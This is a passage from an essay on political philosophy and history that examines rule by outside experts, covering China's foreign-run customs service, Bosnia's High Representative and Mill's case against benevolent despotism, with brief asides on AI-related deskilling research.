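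That concession complicates his use of China as an example. The foreign powers imposed the Service to protect their trade and later used it to recover their loans. Hechter could answer that the Service should be judged by how it behaved, not by the motives behind it. This answer works fairly well for Hart's time, when the Qing received most of the benefit, but less well for the years after 1911, when foreign creditors came first.

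Hechter's definition creates a further problem. His chapter *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* defines alien rule as the governance of one cultural group by people from another, and by governance he means administration. On that definition, a foreign manager whom a government hires is an alien ruler, and so is a conqueror. The definition leaves out whether the governed control their government, as the people of Genoa, another of his examples, did under foreign administration. Like other medieval Italian cities, Genoa hired an outsider as its chief magistrate, or *podestà*, partly because a stranger would not favour any local family. He served a short term, and the city examined his conduct at the end of it.

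Hechter ends by imagining an international market in governance, in which countries could buy administration from abroad. Such a market would be compatible with self-government, provided the buyers could refuse offers and end contracts. The idea therefore does not support rule by foreigners whom nobody can dismiss.

### When a foreign expert is an employee

Historians describe the Customs Service differently, and each description fits some part of its history. Horowitz places it inside the Chinese government, while Jin calls it a "colonial institution". John King Fairbank, whom Robert Bickers quotes in *Purloined letters* (2006), thought the agreement of 1854 foreshadowed joint Chinese and Western administration of the treaty ports.

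The best test of whether foreign experts were employees is whether the government could have dismissed them without suffering for it. A contractual right to dismiss them means little if foreign powers will send warships when the government uses it. The government also needs a replacement, or it will lose the service the experts provided. Prince Gong could dismiss Lay partly because another foreigner, Hart, was available to replace him, but he did not try to end the foreign inspectorate. By this test, Hart was partly an employee, and Aglen was much less of one before 1927.

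Japan came closer than China to truly employing its foreign experts. From the 1860s it hired several thousand foreign engineers, teachers and advisers on fixed contracts, and it replaced most of them as Japanese people learned to do the work. Japan was also bound by unequal treaties, so foreign pressure does not by itself turn every foreign expert into a ruler. A country that could use a foreign company's AI on similar terms could benefit from it without accepting foreign rule.

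But employing experts leaves power with the government, not necessarily with the people. The Qing were Manchus who had conquered China in the seventeenth century, and many Chinese nationalists regarded them as foreigners too. Ordinary Chinese people could not remove them or Hart. *Legal Order from Disorder* credits the Service with acting as a buffer between China and the West and preventing the dynasty's immediate collapse. If so, honest foreign officials helped keep a government in power that its subjects had not chosen.

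### Estlund and the expert/boss fallacy

Hart's skill was a good reason to appoint him, but it did not give him a right to the job. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund makes this point about political authority in general. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that this gives those people authority over everyone else. His reply to an expert who may be right is "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

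The argument Estlund attacks has the same shape as the objection from competence. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) breaks it into steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, those who know the answers should rule, and so the elite should rule. Philosophers call this kind of government epistocracy. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that only an elite knows them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and attacks the claim that those who know the answers should rule.

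A surveyor who is right that a house needs a new roof does not gain the right to replace it and bill the owner. A building inspector may order repairs, but only because the law gives him that power. His knowledge only explains why the law gave it to him.

Estlund thinks a claim to authority must be acceptable to all reasonable people, and that claims based on expertise usually are not. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers giving college graduates or economists more political power. Given the history of such claims, he thinks citizens might reasonably doubt that this would improve decisions, though he does not say they would be right. A Chinese official in 1860 had even better grounds for doubting foreigners, because their troops had just occupied his capital.

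In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan disagrees, answering that "because I know best" is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming that democracy is right. This suspicion has some merit, because a great deal depends on whose objections count as reasonable, and a defender of democracy could define them to suit the conclusion. But even if Estlund's requirement is too strict, Caplan still has to explain why knowledge gives experts a right to be obeyed, since they don't gain one just because the majority's claim is weak.

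The philosopher Jason Brennan, who phrased Estlund's question as "who made you boss?", has a cleverer reply, which Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan argues that a critic of democracy need not claim that experts deserve power, only that ignorant and irrational people should not have power over others. He was writing about voters, but one could say the same of an incompetent government.

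This would give the Qing's subjects a complaint against the Qing, but it would not give Britain a right to rule them, because the most capable foreigner does not gain authority just because a bad government lacks it. Estlund's question applies equally to native despots, and the emperor could not have answered it any better than Hart could.

### When a government refuses good advice

An instrumentalist may grant all this and still reply that advisers' skill helps nobody if a badly run government ignores them, so perhaps experts need the power to command. Hart's experience gives this reply some support. In 1865 he sent the Zongli Yamen a memorandum, written as an outsider's observations, that urged China to reform its finances and adopt Western technology. The court asked senior provincial officials for their opinions of it. Most of them disliked it, and little changed at first; China built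 no lasting railway until the 1880s.

But Hart did have command inside the Service. The Business History Conference's summary calls its heads "virtual autocrats" there, and Hart could dismiss a corrupt clerk without asking a minister. He could not have run an honest department through advice alone. The reply is right that skill often needs authority, but a government can limit that authority to one task and take it back.

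A government that will not even delegate poses a harder problem. The Qing accepted an honest customs service under foreign management only under pressure, after rebels had closed the Shanghai customs house and foreign armies had defeated Qing forces. Without that pressure there might have been no Service, and the central government might have been much poorer. This counts in favour of foreign coercion, though the same coercion fixed the low tariff that limited what the Service could collect.

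Experts whom a government cannot easily dismiss also make its promises more believable. After 1911 Aglen managed some of China's domestic bonds, which investors trusted more because politicians could not easily spend the money set aside for repayment. A government may want to limit itself in this way, but it can do so for a particular debt without giving a foreigner lasting control of its revenue.

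A foreign official who can overrule a government's foolish decisions can also overrule its sensible ones. The government whose surtax Aglen refused to collect in 1927 was weak and short of money, but most governments could have imposed such a tax by passing a law. His knowledge of customs could not settle whether China should put its creditors first, and as long as he could refuse orders, China could not decide that alone.

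## Bosnia's High Representative: international officials with power over elected ones

Since 1997 a foreign official, the High Representative, has dismissed elected Bosnians and imposed laws on Bosnia and Herzegovina. Bosnians have had no means of dismissing him, whereas Chinese governments could, at least formally, dismiss the foreigners who ran their customs.

The High Representatives had expert staff, foreign money and a sincere wish for a peaceful Bosnia, but they were not accountable to the people they governed. They sent no revenue home, so the usual suspicion that foreign rulers have come to enrich themselves hardly applies. The case therefore tests how skilled outsiders with little to gain behave when the people they govern cannot stop them.

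### The office and the Bonn powers

The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a war between Bosnia's Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims). It divided the country into two largely autonomous "entities", the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation. It also set up a weak central state above them, in which representatives of each of the three groups can veto laws.

Annex 10 of the agreement created the High Representative. His job was to monitor the settlement and "facilitate" the parties' own efforts, and he had no authority over the peacekeeping troops. But Article V made him the "final authority in theater" on what the civilian part of the agreement meant.

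For two years the High Representative could do little while wartime leaders kept refugees from going home. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council (PIC), the group of governments and organisations overseeing the settlement, met in Bonn. In the *PIC Bonn Conclusions*, it welcomed his "intention" to use his final authority to make binding decisions "as he judges necessary". He could arrange meetings of the common institutions, impose interim measures when the parties could not agree, and take "other measures" to carry out the agreement, including action against officials he found to have violated it.

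The legal basis for these "Bonn powers" is odd. DIPublico's *The High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* says that the PIC listed no powers and set no limits, but only welcomed what he intended to do. In effect, he acquired the powers by reading them into his own right of interpretation. The UN Security Council endorsed this reading in June 1998, according to Bart Szewczyk's *The EU in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2010), a study for the EU's security institute (EUISS).

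The study counts 895 decisions up to the end of 2009:

| Period | All decisions | Removals and suspensions | Judicial reform | People indicted for war crimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–98 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1999–2001 | 230 | 74 | 14 | 0 |
| 2002–05 | 498 | 68 | 135 | 104 |
| 2006–09 | 137 | 35 | 33 | 7 |

The other decisions dealt with matters such as refugees' property, state symbols and the economy. The second column probably understates the dismissals. According to the Belfer Center, High Representative Paddy Ashdown dismissed 60 elected politicians on 30 June 2004, but the study lists only six removals for that year. It seems to count most of the others under war crimes, because Ashdown was punishing Bosnian Serb leaders for failing to help the tribunal in The Hague.

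### Common licence plates

After the war, a car's licence plate showed which side's authorities had issued it, so driving into another group's territory could be dangerous. The three groups' leaders could not agree on a common design. Hina, the Croatian news agency, reported from Bonn that they had until 31 January 1998 to agree, or High Representative Carlos Westendorp would choose a design for them.

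The plates he introduced used only letters that look the same in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and they did not show where a car came from. Far more people began to drive across the internal boundary, and the plates became a standard example of what the office did well.

This success needed very little local knowledge, since almost any neutral design would have worked. No leader wanted to be seen giving way to the others, but Westendorp could settle the matter because he belonged to none of the groups. Medieval Italian cities sometimes hired strangers as magistrates for a similar reason. The imposition was also fairly mild, because under the Bonn terms an interim measure lasts only until Bosnia's own institutions agree on something consistent with the peace agreement.

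The threat of an imposed decision sometimes made leaders agree. The Independent reported that at Bonn they finally agreed on a passport design and a citizenship law. But Westendorp still had to impose the law later that month.

### Dismissing elected officials

Some dismissals arguably helped elected institutions work. In 1999 Westendorp removed Nikola Poplašen, the president of Republika Srpska, who had refused for nearly six months to nominate a prime minister with a majority in the assembly. The EUISS study defends the removal as protecting democracy from a president who abused a ceremonial power. His supporters protested at first, but the Serb government soon accepted the decision and later had police keep Poplašen out of his office.

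Other dismissals are much harder to defend. *Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin 2003) describes the removal of Mile Marčeta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar, a town that Croats controlled after the war. Marčeta was a moderate who campaigned for refugees to return, and Croat extremists had beaten him badly when he came back himself. International officials in the area resented his complaints about their slow progress and lobbied against him. In 1999 the next High Representative, Wolfgang Petritsch, removed him, saying that the attack and continuing threats prevented him from doing his job. Mill had warned that foreign rulers trust the people who give them least trouble, and these officials made that mistake without any financial motive.

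In June 2004, Ashdown removed Dragan Kalinić as speaker of Republika Srpska's assembly and as leader of its main Serb party. Such decisions normally barred people from all public office, from standing in elections and from holding party posts. Kalinić and another dismissed official appealed to Bosnia's Constitutional Court.

The court found a violation of Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy, because dismissed officials had nowhere to challenge the decisions. The High Representative then ordered the authorities not to carry out the ruling. According to *Bosnia* (Knoll 2007), he claimed that carrying it out would breach Article 25 of the UN Charter, which binds states to obey the Security Council. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear Kalinić's complaint, reasoning that the High Representative's powers came from the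 Security Council and so fell outside its jurisdiction. The office lifted the ban in August 2009 but insisted that the original decision had been valid.

Christian Schwarz-Schilling, the High Representative who blocked the ruling, wrote in *Bosnia Run by the Bosnians* that he was determined to use the Bonn powers as little as possible. He still would not let a Bosnian court create a way to review them.

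### The comparison with British India

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin ran the European Stability Initiative, a research institute in Berlin and Sarajevo. They argued that the High Representative's office had come to resemble the East India Company's government of British India. In both places, foreigners believed in progress imposed from above and assumed that they understood a people's true interests better than the people did. Knaus and Martin accepted one large difference, that Bosnians had agreed to international administration in a peace treaty.

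Knaus and Martin's main evidence was how the powers had spread. Westendorp first used them against threats to the peace. By 2003, they wrote, an "emergency" could mean inefficient tax collection, and the office's enemies were businessmen who evaded sales tax. Each time the foreigners solved one problem, they found another that explained why Bosnia still needed them.

The reform of the courts shows how this could happen without bad intentions. In 2000 the office set up a procedure for investigating citizens' complaints against judges and prosecutors, but it led to only six dismissals nationwide. The investigators complained that the method required proof, so the office dropped it and made every judge and prosecutor resign and reapply, including those who had already passed a review and received life tenure. The Council of Europe, which oversees the human rights convention, objected that this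 was a disciplinary process without the usual safeguards, but the office went ahead because nobody in Bosnia could stop it.

Knaus and Martin noted that the High Representative's office answered to no elected body. It reported to the Peace Implementation Council, whose meetings it chaired and whose reports it usually drafted. Mill's plan for India had relied on officials with no interest except the good of the governed, and Bosnia had officials fairly close to that description. Knaus and Martin thought such missions still had their own interests, because like other institutions they avoid blame and prolong their existence.

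They still allowed for emergency powers, drawing on Machiavelli's account of the Roman dictator, whom the republic appointed for a specific task and for no more than six months. For Bosnia, they wanted emergencies defined in advance and someone other than the High Representative to judge whether an emergency was over. They also wanted an independent commission to review every past dismissal.

### The replies

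Braithwaite, the office's director of communications, replied in *Letter to the Guardian* that the comparison was "preposterous". He wrote that the war had left 250,000 dead and the country's institutions in ruins, and that many Bosnians had begged for intervention. Later counts put the deaths nearer 100,000, but that hardly affects his argument. It is a good defence of intervening in 1995 and of the early use of the Bonn powers, but it does less to explain why an official needed unreviewable powers over tax and weights and measures several years later.

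Perry (2003) argued in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj* that most Bosnians seemed to agree with the imposed laws and dismissals, because few protested. But people can have other reasons for keeping quiet. Knaus and Martin report that after the High Representative suspended ten judges, a prosecutor and a deputy minister in May 2002, hardly any judges dared to criticise his plans. Transitions Online's *Dubious Democracy by Fiat* complained that Bosnians were conspicuously absent from the debate.

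Polls are better evidence, and they partly support Perry. In 2009, 60 per cent of Bosniaks and 59 per cent of Croats still thought the office necessary, but 63 per cent of Serbs did not. Bosnians also had very little trust in their own politicians, and 79 per cent told pollsters in 2008 that no party represented their views. On Hechter's view that foreign rulers gain legitimacy when people accept them, the office had some legitimacy among Bosniaks and Croats but not much among Serbs. The split also shows how hard it is to say whose self-government is at stake. Many Bosniaks saw the High Representative as protecting the Bosnian state from Serb leaders who wanted to break it up, while many Serbs thought he was taking away powers that Dayton had given to Republika Srpska.

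The EUISS study makes the most thorough case for the powers. It argues that the three groups' vetoes would otherwise have brought the state to a halt, and that nationalist leaders, some of whom wanted to secede, had little interest in making it work. In 2009, for example, Republika Srpska's assembly claimed that the central state had stolen 63 of its powers. The High Representative annulled the claim, and the study says this may have prevented a dangerous conflict. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, also accepted in 2005 that use of the powers had benefited Bosnia.

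Critics and defenders of the High Representative agreed on more than the argument about India suggests. The EUISS study admits that the early dismissals looked arbitrary and that the economic decisions were hard to justify, and it recommends a formal hearing before each decision. Bieber (2003), in *Far From Raj*, wanted the High Representative to start and assist a process in which Bosnians reformed their own institutions. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should make the final decision. Under the EUISS proposal, the High Representative would listen to everyone and publish his reasons, but public opinion would be the only check on him afterwards. Knaus and Martin wanted somebody with the power to overrule him.

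### Do politicians leave the hard decisions to the outsider?

Another objection is that the High Representative made Bosnia's politicians less responsible. If he will impose an unpopular reform anyway, they can let him do it and then blame him.

A little algebra shows how strong this temptation could be. Suppose a reform will bring a politician a benefit *b* once it is in force, whoever passes it, and that voting for it costs him *c* in lost support. Without an outsider, he gains by voting for it if *b* is greater than *c*. Now suppose there is a chance *q* that the outsider will impose the reform if the politicians do not. Waiting is then worth *q* × *b*, so he gains by voting for it only if

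*b* − *c* > *q* × *b*, or *c* < (1 − *q*) × *b*

If *q* is 0.8, the benefit has to be more than five times the cost. Threatening to dismiss politicians who obstruct reform has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting riskier. Ashdown used both methods. He told parliament in December 2002 that the less it reformed, the more he would have to.

The best evidence for the dependency claim comes from what followed the elections of November 2000, when a coalition of non-nationalist parties defeated the nationalists. The High Representative still imposed ten laws the day after the vote. Knaus and Martin report that important parties in the coalition refused to form a government unless his office took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic policies. One party also asked him in writing to penalise anyone who obstructed change. An official in his office complained in an email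 that local parties were trying to use the office against their opponents.

Some journalists felt the same temptation. One wrote in the newspaper *Oslobodjenje* that it would be great if Petritsch had won the election, since he needed no coalition to get things done.

Not all politicians wanted this. In 2001 the head of the central government, Zlatko Lagumdžija, protested that Bosnian authorities were being blamed for the failures of international organisations. He asked Western governments to say what Bosnia had to do to become a "normal" country. His complaint suggests that each side could be blamed for the other's failures, and voters may have struggled to know whom to punish.

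This evidence shows that some politicians tried to hand over hard decisions, but not that they would have made those decisions if the office had not existed. Testing that would require a second Bosnia with the same war, constitution and leaders but no High Representative. Comparing times or places within Bosnia does not solve the problem, because High Representatives intervened most where politicians were already deadlocked. Intervention and deadlock would occur together even if intervention did not cause deadlock.

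The nearest thing to an experiment began in 2006, when Schwarz-Schilling took over and the PIC announced it would close the office within a year. The number of decisions fell from 91 in 2005 to 12 in 2008. If dependency had been the main problem, politicians should have begun to take more responsibility. Instead, by June 2007 the PIC had postponed the closure and was reporting a severe deterioration in the political atmosphere.

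This counts against the simplest version of the claim, though not decisively. The High Representative's restraint was not the only change, since the European peacekeeping force also shrank from 6,300 soldiers in December 2004 to 2,000 in September 2009, and talks on a new constitution failed. He also kept his powers, so politicians could still hope that he or a successor would use them. Habits formed over eight years might have taken more than two or three years to disappear.

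*The High Representative in Bosnia-Herzegovina* (2022) offers a rival explanation, blaming the failure of democratic institutions on a lack of co-operation between the three ethnic groups. The constitution rewards leaders for defending their own group, and the vetoes let them do it by blocking everyone else. These rules could have produced the same deadlock even if leaders had no foreigner to rely on. Both explanations may be partly right, and the claim about incentives is in any case separate from whether rule by others weakens people's abilities.

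### Schmidt and Dodik

The office became much more active again under Christian Schmidt, a former German minister who took over in 2021. Hadzovic (2026), in *Odlazak Nijemca koji je trajno promijenio BiH*, describes Schmidt's use of the Bonn powers as the most intensive in fifteen years. Just after polls closed in the October 2022 general election, Schmidt changed the Federation's constitution and Bosnia's election law. ConstitutionNet's *The Bonn Powers in Bosnia and Herzegovina* says this surprised local politicians.

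His appointment was also disputed. Ivan Pepic (2025) notes that he was the only High Representative whom the Security Council never confirmed in any form. Russia, China and Republika Srpska did not recognise him.

Schmidt's chief opponent was Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, who rejected his authority and repeatedly threatened secession. In 2023 Schmidt imposed a law that made it a crime to disobey his decisions, and Dodik signed legislation defying them. In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from politics for six years. An appeal court upheld the sentence in August, the election commission ended his presidency, and he paid a fine instead of going to prison.

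Unlike Marčeta and Kalinić, Dodik had a trial and an appeal, so part of Knaus and Martin's complaint does not apply to his case. But Schmidt himself, without a vote in parliament, had made it a crime to disobey him.

After the conviction removed Dodik from office, his party's candidate, Željka Cvijanović, still won a second term as the Serb member of Bosnia's presidency in October 2026. 24 Chasa's *Новите членове на Президентството на Босна и Херцеговина встъпиха в длъжност* reports that when she took office, she said people in Bosnia could no longer expect someone else to solve their problems. She was making the dependency argument, although her party gains from a weaker High Representative.

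### An acting High Representative

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026 and left at the end of June. Ferstl (2026), in *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*, reports that American pressure was said to be behind the resignation. According to N1's *Schmidt*, Dodik claimed that Republika Srpska had arranged it in a deal with the Trump administration. Dodik had good reason to exaggerate his influence. But if the American government did push Schmidt out, a foreign government removed an official whom Bosnian voters had no power to remove.

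His American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative on 1 July. According to Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*, the members of the PIC could not agree on a permanent successor. The United States and Italy proposed an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, but the European members would not accept him. Germany and France proposed a Frenchman, René Troccaz, whom Washington would not support. The PIC missed its own deadline of 14 July. In early December Crishock said he would stay, with the full powers of the office, until the members agreed.

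The governments that control the office have wanted to close it since 2006. They made closure depend on the "5+2 agenda", a list of tasks and political conditions that Bosnia has still not completed. One of the main obstacles is a dispute over who owns the property of the former Yugoslav state. In N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*, Crishock insists that only a law passed by the central state can settle it. Republika Srpska's leaders want the office closed, but they also claim that such property on the entity's territory belongs to the entity.

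Milan Petković, a lawyer quoted in Marjanović's *Ko će staviti tačku na međunarodni nadzor nad BiH?*, thinks the office is unlikely ever to close on these terms and that the PIC should shut it instead of appointing anyone new. Petritsch, who dismissed Marčeta, now also questions the need for the office. Those who want to keep it can still point to Republika Srpska's attacks on the central state. But the original reason for the Bonn powers was the danger of another war, and in October 2026 Schmidt said he saw no such danger.

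## Mill's despot of superhuman ability: what rule by others does to the ruled

In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill imagined a ruler who was more or less always right, which nobody claimed of Bosnia's High Representatives. He was answering the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were good. Mill thought this saying would be wrong even if good despots were common.

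### The all-seeing monarch

Mill began by pointing out how much the saying assumes. Even a well-meaning despot would in effect have to be "all-seeing", because he would need to know in detail how every branch of government was working in every district, with only twenty-four hours a day to find out. Otherwise, he would need to pick out many honest and able officials, and the few people fit to supervise them. Mill thought the task so hard that a good man would agree to it only to rescue his country from something intolerable.

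Mill then granted the point for the sake of argument ("Suppose the difficulty vanquished") and asked what would be left. His answer was one man of superhuman mental activity managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". The argument applies equally to a foreign despot, since an all-seeing foreigner would leave people just as little to do. It therefore does not depend on Mill's complaints about foreigners' ignorance.

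People under such a ruler would first lose their motive to think about public affairs. Mill believed that few people study a question hard if their conclusions can make no difference, or train for work that nobody will ever let them do.

Mill expected the people's abilities to decline next. Most would understand government only as well as someone who has never held a tool understands a craft, though people would still run farms and shops, scholars would still study nature, and the despot would train capable officials.

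They would also come to care less about one another. Mill wrote that "the food of feeling is action," and he thought people who can do nothing for their country stop caring about it. They would turn to making money and, once they had enough, to amusing themselves.

Mill thought public duties had the opposite effect. Most jobs in his England were routine, but a shopkeeper who sat on a jury or held a parish office had to weigh interests other than his own, often beside people with more practice at it. Mill believed this made such men very different from those who had only sold goods over a counter. He thought the large juries and assembly of Athens had done far more for its citizens.

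Making the ruler more competent does not answer this argument, and may even make things worse. Mill observed that a bad despot may leave people alone once his own pleasures are provided for, whereas a good one insists on teaching them to do their own business better. His example was Colbert, Louis XIV's able minister, who told French manufacturers which processes to use. Mill concluded that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. He claimed that the mild rule of Augustus had left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his crueller successor, Tiberius. That is a guess about Roman psychology, and other things could explain their submission. Decades of civil war had already killed many of the people who might have resisted, and anyone who commanded the legions was hard to remove.

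### A despot who permits free opinion

A despot who saw this danger could allow a free press, let towns manage their own affairs and consult an elected council, while keeping the final decision on laws and taxes. Mill accepted that this would remove much of the passivity.

But people who can form their own opinions will sometimes disagree with the government, and now they have newspapers and councils to say so in. Mill argued that if the despot gives way when most of them are against him, he is no longer a despot but a constitutional king whom nobody can remove. If he refuses, he must either silence the opposition or face a permanent quarrel with his people, which Mill was sure he would lose.

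British Hong Kong does not fit this prediction well. London appointed its governors until 1997, and voters did not directly elect any members of its legislature until 1991. Yet in its last few decades the colony had a lively press that often criticised the government, and no struggle between governor and people brought the system down. The governors gave way on some matters, such as police corruption after protests in 1973, and held firm on others. So a ruler can stay between Mill's two choices for a long time, perhaps especially when people fear the likely alternative more.

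Hong Kong fits Mill's next point much better. He wrote that however much liberty such a despot allowed, people could never forget that they held it "on sufferance", because he could legally take it back. They would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent or indulgent master". Hong Kong's colonial government long kept laws that let it close newspapers, though it seldom used them. Residents had no vote on the transfer to China in 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, and some of the best-known critical newspapers and websites closed soon afterwards. Decades of fairly good government by the British had given residents no power to keep their freedoms under the next ruler. (Philosophers call freedom from this kind of dependence non-domination.)

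### Why the developmental argument still depends on results

Mill judged a government partly by whether it improves people's abilities. Because he treated this improvement as one result among others, the others can outweigh it.

Suppose an outsider's hospitals would save 10,000 children a year, but its rule would leave adults somewhat less interested in politics and less skilled at it. Someone who cares only about results has to weigh the children's lives against the effect on adults, and it is hard to believe that the effect on adults should count for more.

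Mill would have given the adults' loss great weight. He wrote that we may forgive a government almost any fault compatible with progress if it helps a people towards their next stage of progress. But he used the same reasoning to defend despotism over peoples he called barbarous, and even to suggest that slavery could speed up progress in a very early society by accustoming people to steady work. Because this reasoning can be used to excuse slavery, it gives little protection to a people whom foreigners have judged backward.

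Outside rulers could also try to answer the developmental argument by educating the people they rule. In 1882 Lord Ripon, the Viceroy of India, proposed giving more power to local boards with elected members. In his resolution he gave political education as the main purpose, and he did not expect the boards to run things better than British officials at first.

Mill had already replied to this idea. He thought that any education which aims to make people more than machines eventually leads them to demand control of their own actions. He pointed out that the Jesuits had taught the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, who then turned against much of what the Jesuits stood for. On this view, a despot must educate his subjects well to avoid stunting them, but a good education will lead them to want his rule to end.

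India's history mostly supports Mill. Many of the politicians who ended British rule had studied at British universities or served on Ripon's boards and the later provincial councils. China fits his argument less well. Students led the protests of 1989, as Mill would have predicted, but the government crushed the protests and kept its monopoly on power even as it sent tens of millions more young people to university. Educated people may want control without being able to get it, and some may value a good income more.

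Even if Mill was right, his reply shows only that good foreign rule would eventually undermine itself, not that it would be wrong in the meantime. A colonial official who saw himself as a teacher could accept Mill's whole reply and still think his own rule was justified.

### What juries, polling stations and ballots do to people

Mill's main evidence that participation improves people was the quality of the speeches that Athenian orators expected their audiences to follow. Modern researchers have tested narrower claims with better methods. Their main difficulty is that people who already care about politics are more likely to take part, so simply comparing those who take part with those who don't would make participation look more educational than it is. The best studies avoid this problem by using cases in which a lottery, a date of birth or a change in the law decided who took part.

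Juries come closest to what Mill had in mind. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), Gastil, Deess and colleagues collected records of 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and matched about two-thirds of them to voting records. They compared jurors who had deliberated to those whose trials had ended early, for example because of a mistrial.

The effect appeared among people who had voted in fewer than half of previous elections and then served in a criminal trial. Their later turnout was about 4 percentage points higher if the jury reached a verdict, and about 7 points higher if it deadlocked on at least one charge. Deadlocked juries deliberated for nine hours on average and the others for about three and a half, so longer deliberation may have left a stronger impression. Frequent voters and jurors in civil trials showed no significant change.

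Alternates, who hear the evidence but do not deliberate, showed no significant change either. This fits Mill's view that people learn more from deciding than from listening. But the estimate for alternates was about 2 points with a wide margin of error, so their true gain could have been as large as the jurors'. The result for juries that reached a verdict is also uncertain, since it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

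Higher turnout does not show that jurors became wiser or better informed. Democratic Audit's *People who serve on juries are more likely to involve themselves* reports that Gastil's wider research found that formerly infrequent voters also paid more attention to the news and talked more about community issues after serving. These changes are closer to what Mill claimed, but the evidence for them relies partly on what jurors said about themselves.

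Spain offers a cleaner test, because it drafts its polling officers by lottery and can prosecute those who fail to appear. The officers spend a long day checking voters' identities and counting ballots. Artes and Jurado (2023), in *Compulsory civic duty and turnout*, followed 279 people who served in the general election of April 2019. A month later, they were about 8 per cent more likely to vote than people who had not served, but by November the difference had disappeared. Their answers to eleven questions about voting and democracy had hardly changed. The effect on turnout came mainly from people who already thought voting was important, so serving seems to have reminded them of that belief.

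Voting itself seems to teach people little. In *Does voting have upstream and downstream consequences?*, Holbein and Rangel (2020) compared young people in two countries whose birthdays fell just before or just after the cut-off for voting. Those who were old enough voted far more, but this had no measurable effect on their political interest or knowledge, before the election or in the months and years after. In *Is Voting Transformative?*, Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023) then combined the results of every study they could find that used a sound method for separating cause from effect. People who had been induced to vote did not differ from similar people who had not been, in their wider attitudes or behaviour.

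It is less clear whether voters at least learn about the election in front of them. In San Francisco in 2011, Victoria Shineman made it easier for some residents to register and vote, and offered them money for voting. Shineman (2016), in *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed*, reports that these residents also learned more about what was on the ballot. But The Wilson Quarterly (2009) describes an experiment by Loewen, Milner and Hicks in which students who had to vote to collect $25 learned no more about politics than other students. San Francisco's ballot included eight propositions and three city offices, so its voters may have had more to look up.

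The largest recent test comes from Belgium, where voting had been compulsory since 1893. Flanders, its largest region, made voting voluntary for local elections from 2024, while the rest of the country kept it compulsory. Dieter Stiers and Shane Singh surveyed Belgians before and after the change (Dolan 2026, *Forcing people to vote doesn't make them more engaged citizens, study finds*). Their sample fell from 6,067 people at the start to 2,744 at the end.

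Turnout fell from about 92 per cent in 2018 to 63 per cent in Flanders, and from 87 to 84 per cent in the rest of Belgium. Yet political knowledge, interest in politics and people's confidence in their own ability to take part changed in the same way in both places. Even people who stopped voting showed no measurable drop in interest. Stiers cautions that attitudes may change slowly, and that the Flemish had voted in compulsory national elections only four months earlier.

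### How far the evidence counts against Mill

These studies make it hard to believe that voting every few years educates anyone much. They are weaker evidence against Mill's argument about despotism, because everyone in them lived in a democracy. A Flemish voter who stayed at home could still vote next time, and parties still had a reason to explain themselves to her. Mill thought the main benefit of freedom went to people who were, or expected to become, full citizens. A despot would take that status away from everyone, including the people who follow politics and explain it to their friends.

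But this defence leaves Mill's claim about exclusion without good evidence, since nobody can assign whole peoples to despots at random. The history he relied on does not support it much either. Indians under British rule founded newspapers and a national party and campaigned for decades, rather than becoming indifferent to public affairs. Exclusion seems to have given many of them a reason to think about politics, at least while they had some hope of ending it.

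Recent research on AI comes closer to Mill's idea that people lose abilities when something more capable does their work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who search the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Once they were used to AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

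*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than pupils who had no chatbot, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers, instead of answers, largely avoided this loss.

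These people regularly practised searching for growths and solving equations, whereas most citizens seldom practise political judgement and so have less of it to lose. Still, the second experiment suggests how an outsider might try to avoid stunting people, by leaving them problems to solve and offering only hints. But Mill thought people reason hard about public questions only if their conclusions will have some practical use. On that view, a town council would have little reason to think hard if the governor always corrected its mistakes. If the outsider lets the mistakes stand, the council may learn something, but public services such as drains will be worse for a while. An outsider therefore has to give up some of its better results to get the benefit that Mill cared about most.

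### Citizens who hardly take part

Most citizens of democracies govern very little. They vote every few years, and a single vote almost never decides anything. A reader commenting on an essay about handing power to AI systems, by the research organisation Forethought, argued that most people already have no real political power but can still direct their own lives, and that they might live more freely under "a benevolent Emperor Claudius".

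People also develop through other activities. A nurse on a busy ward makes hard judgements every day, and parents learn to put somebody else's interests first. Mill conceded that private business develops some practical ability, but he thought its range was narrow. That may have been true of clerks and shopkeepers in 1861, but it is less true of people who now spend years training for skilled work.

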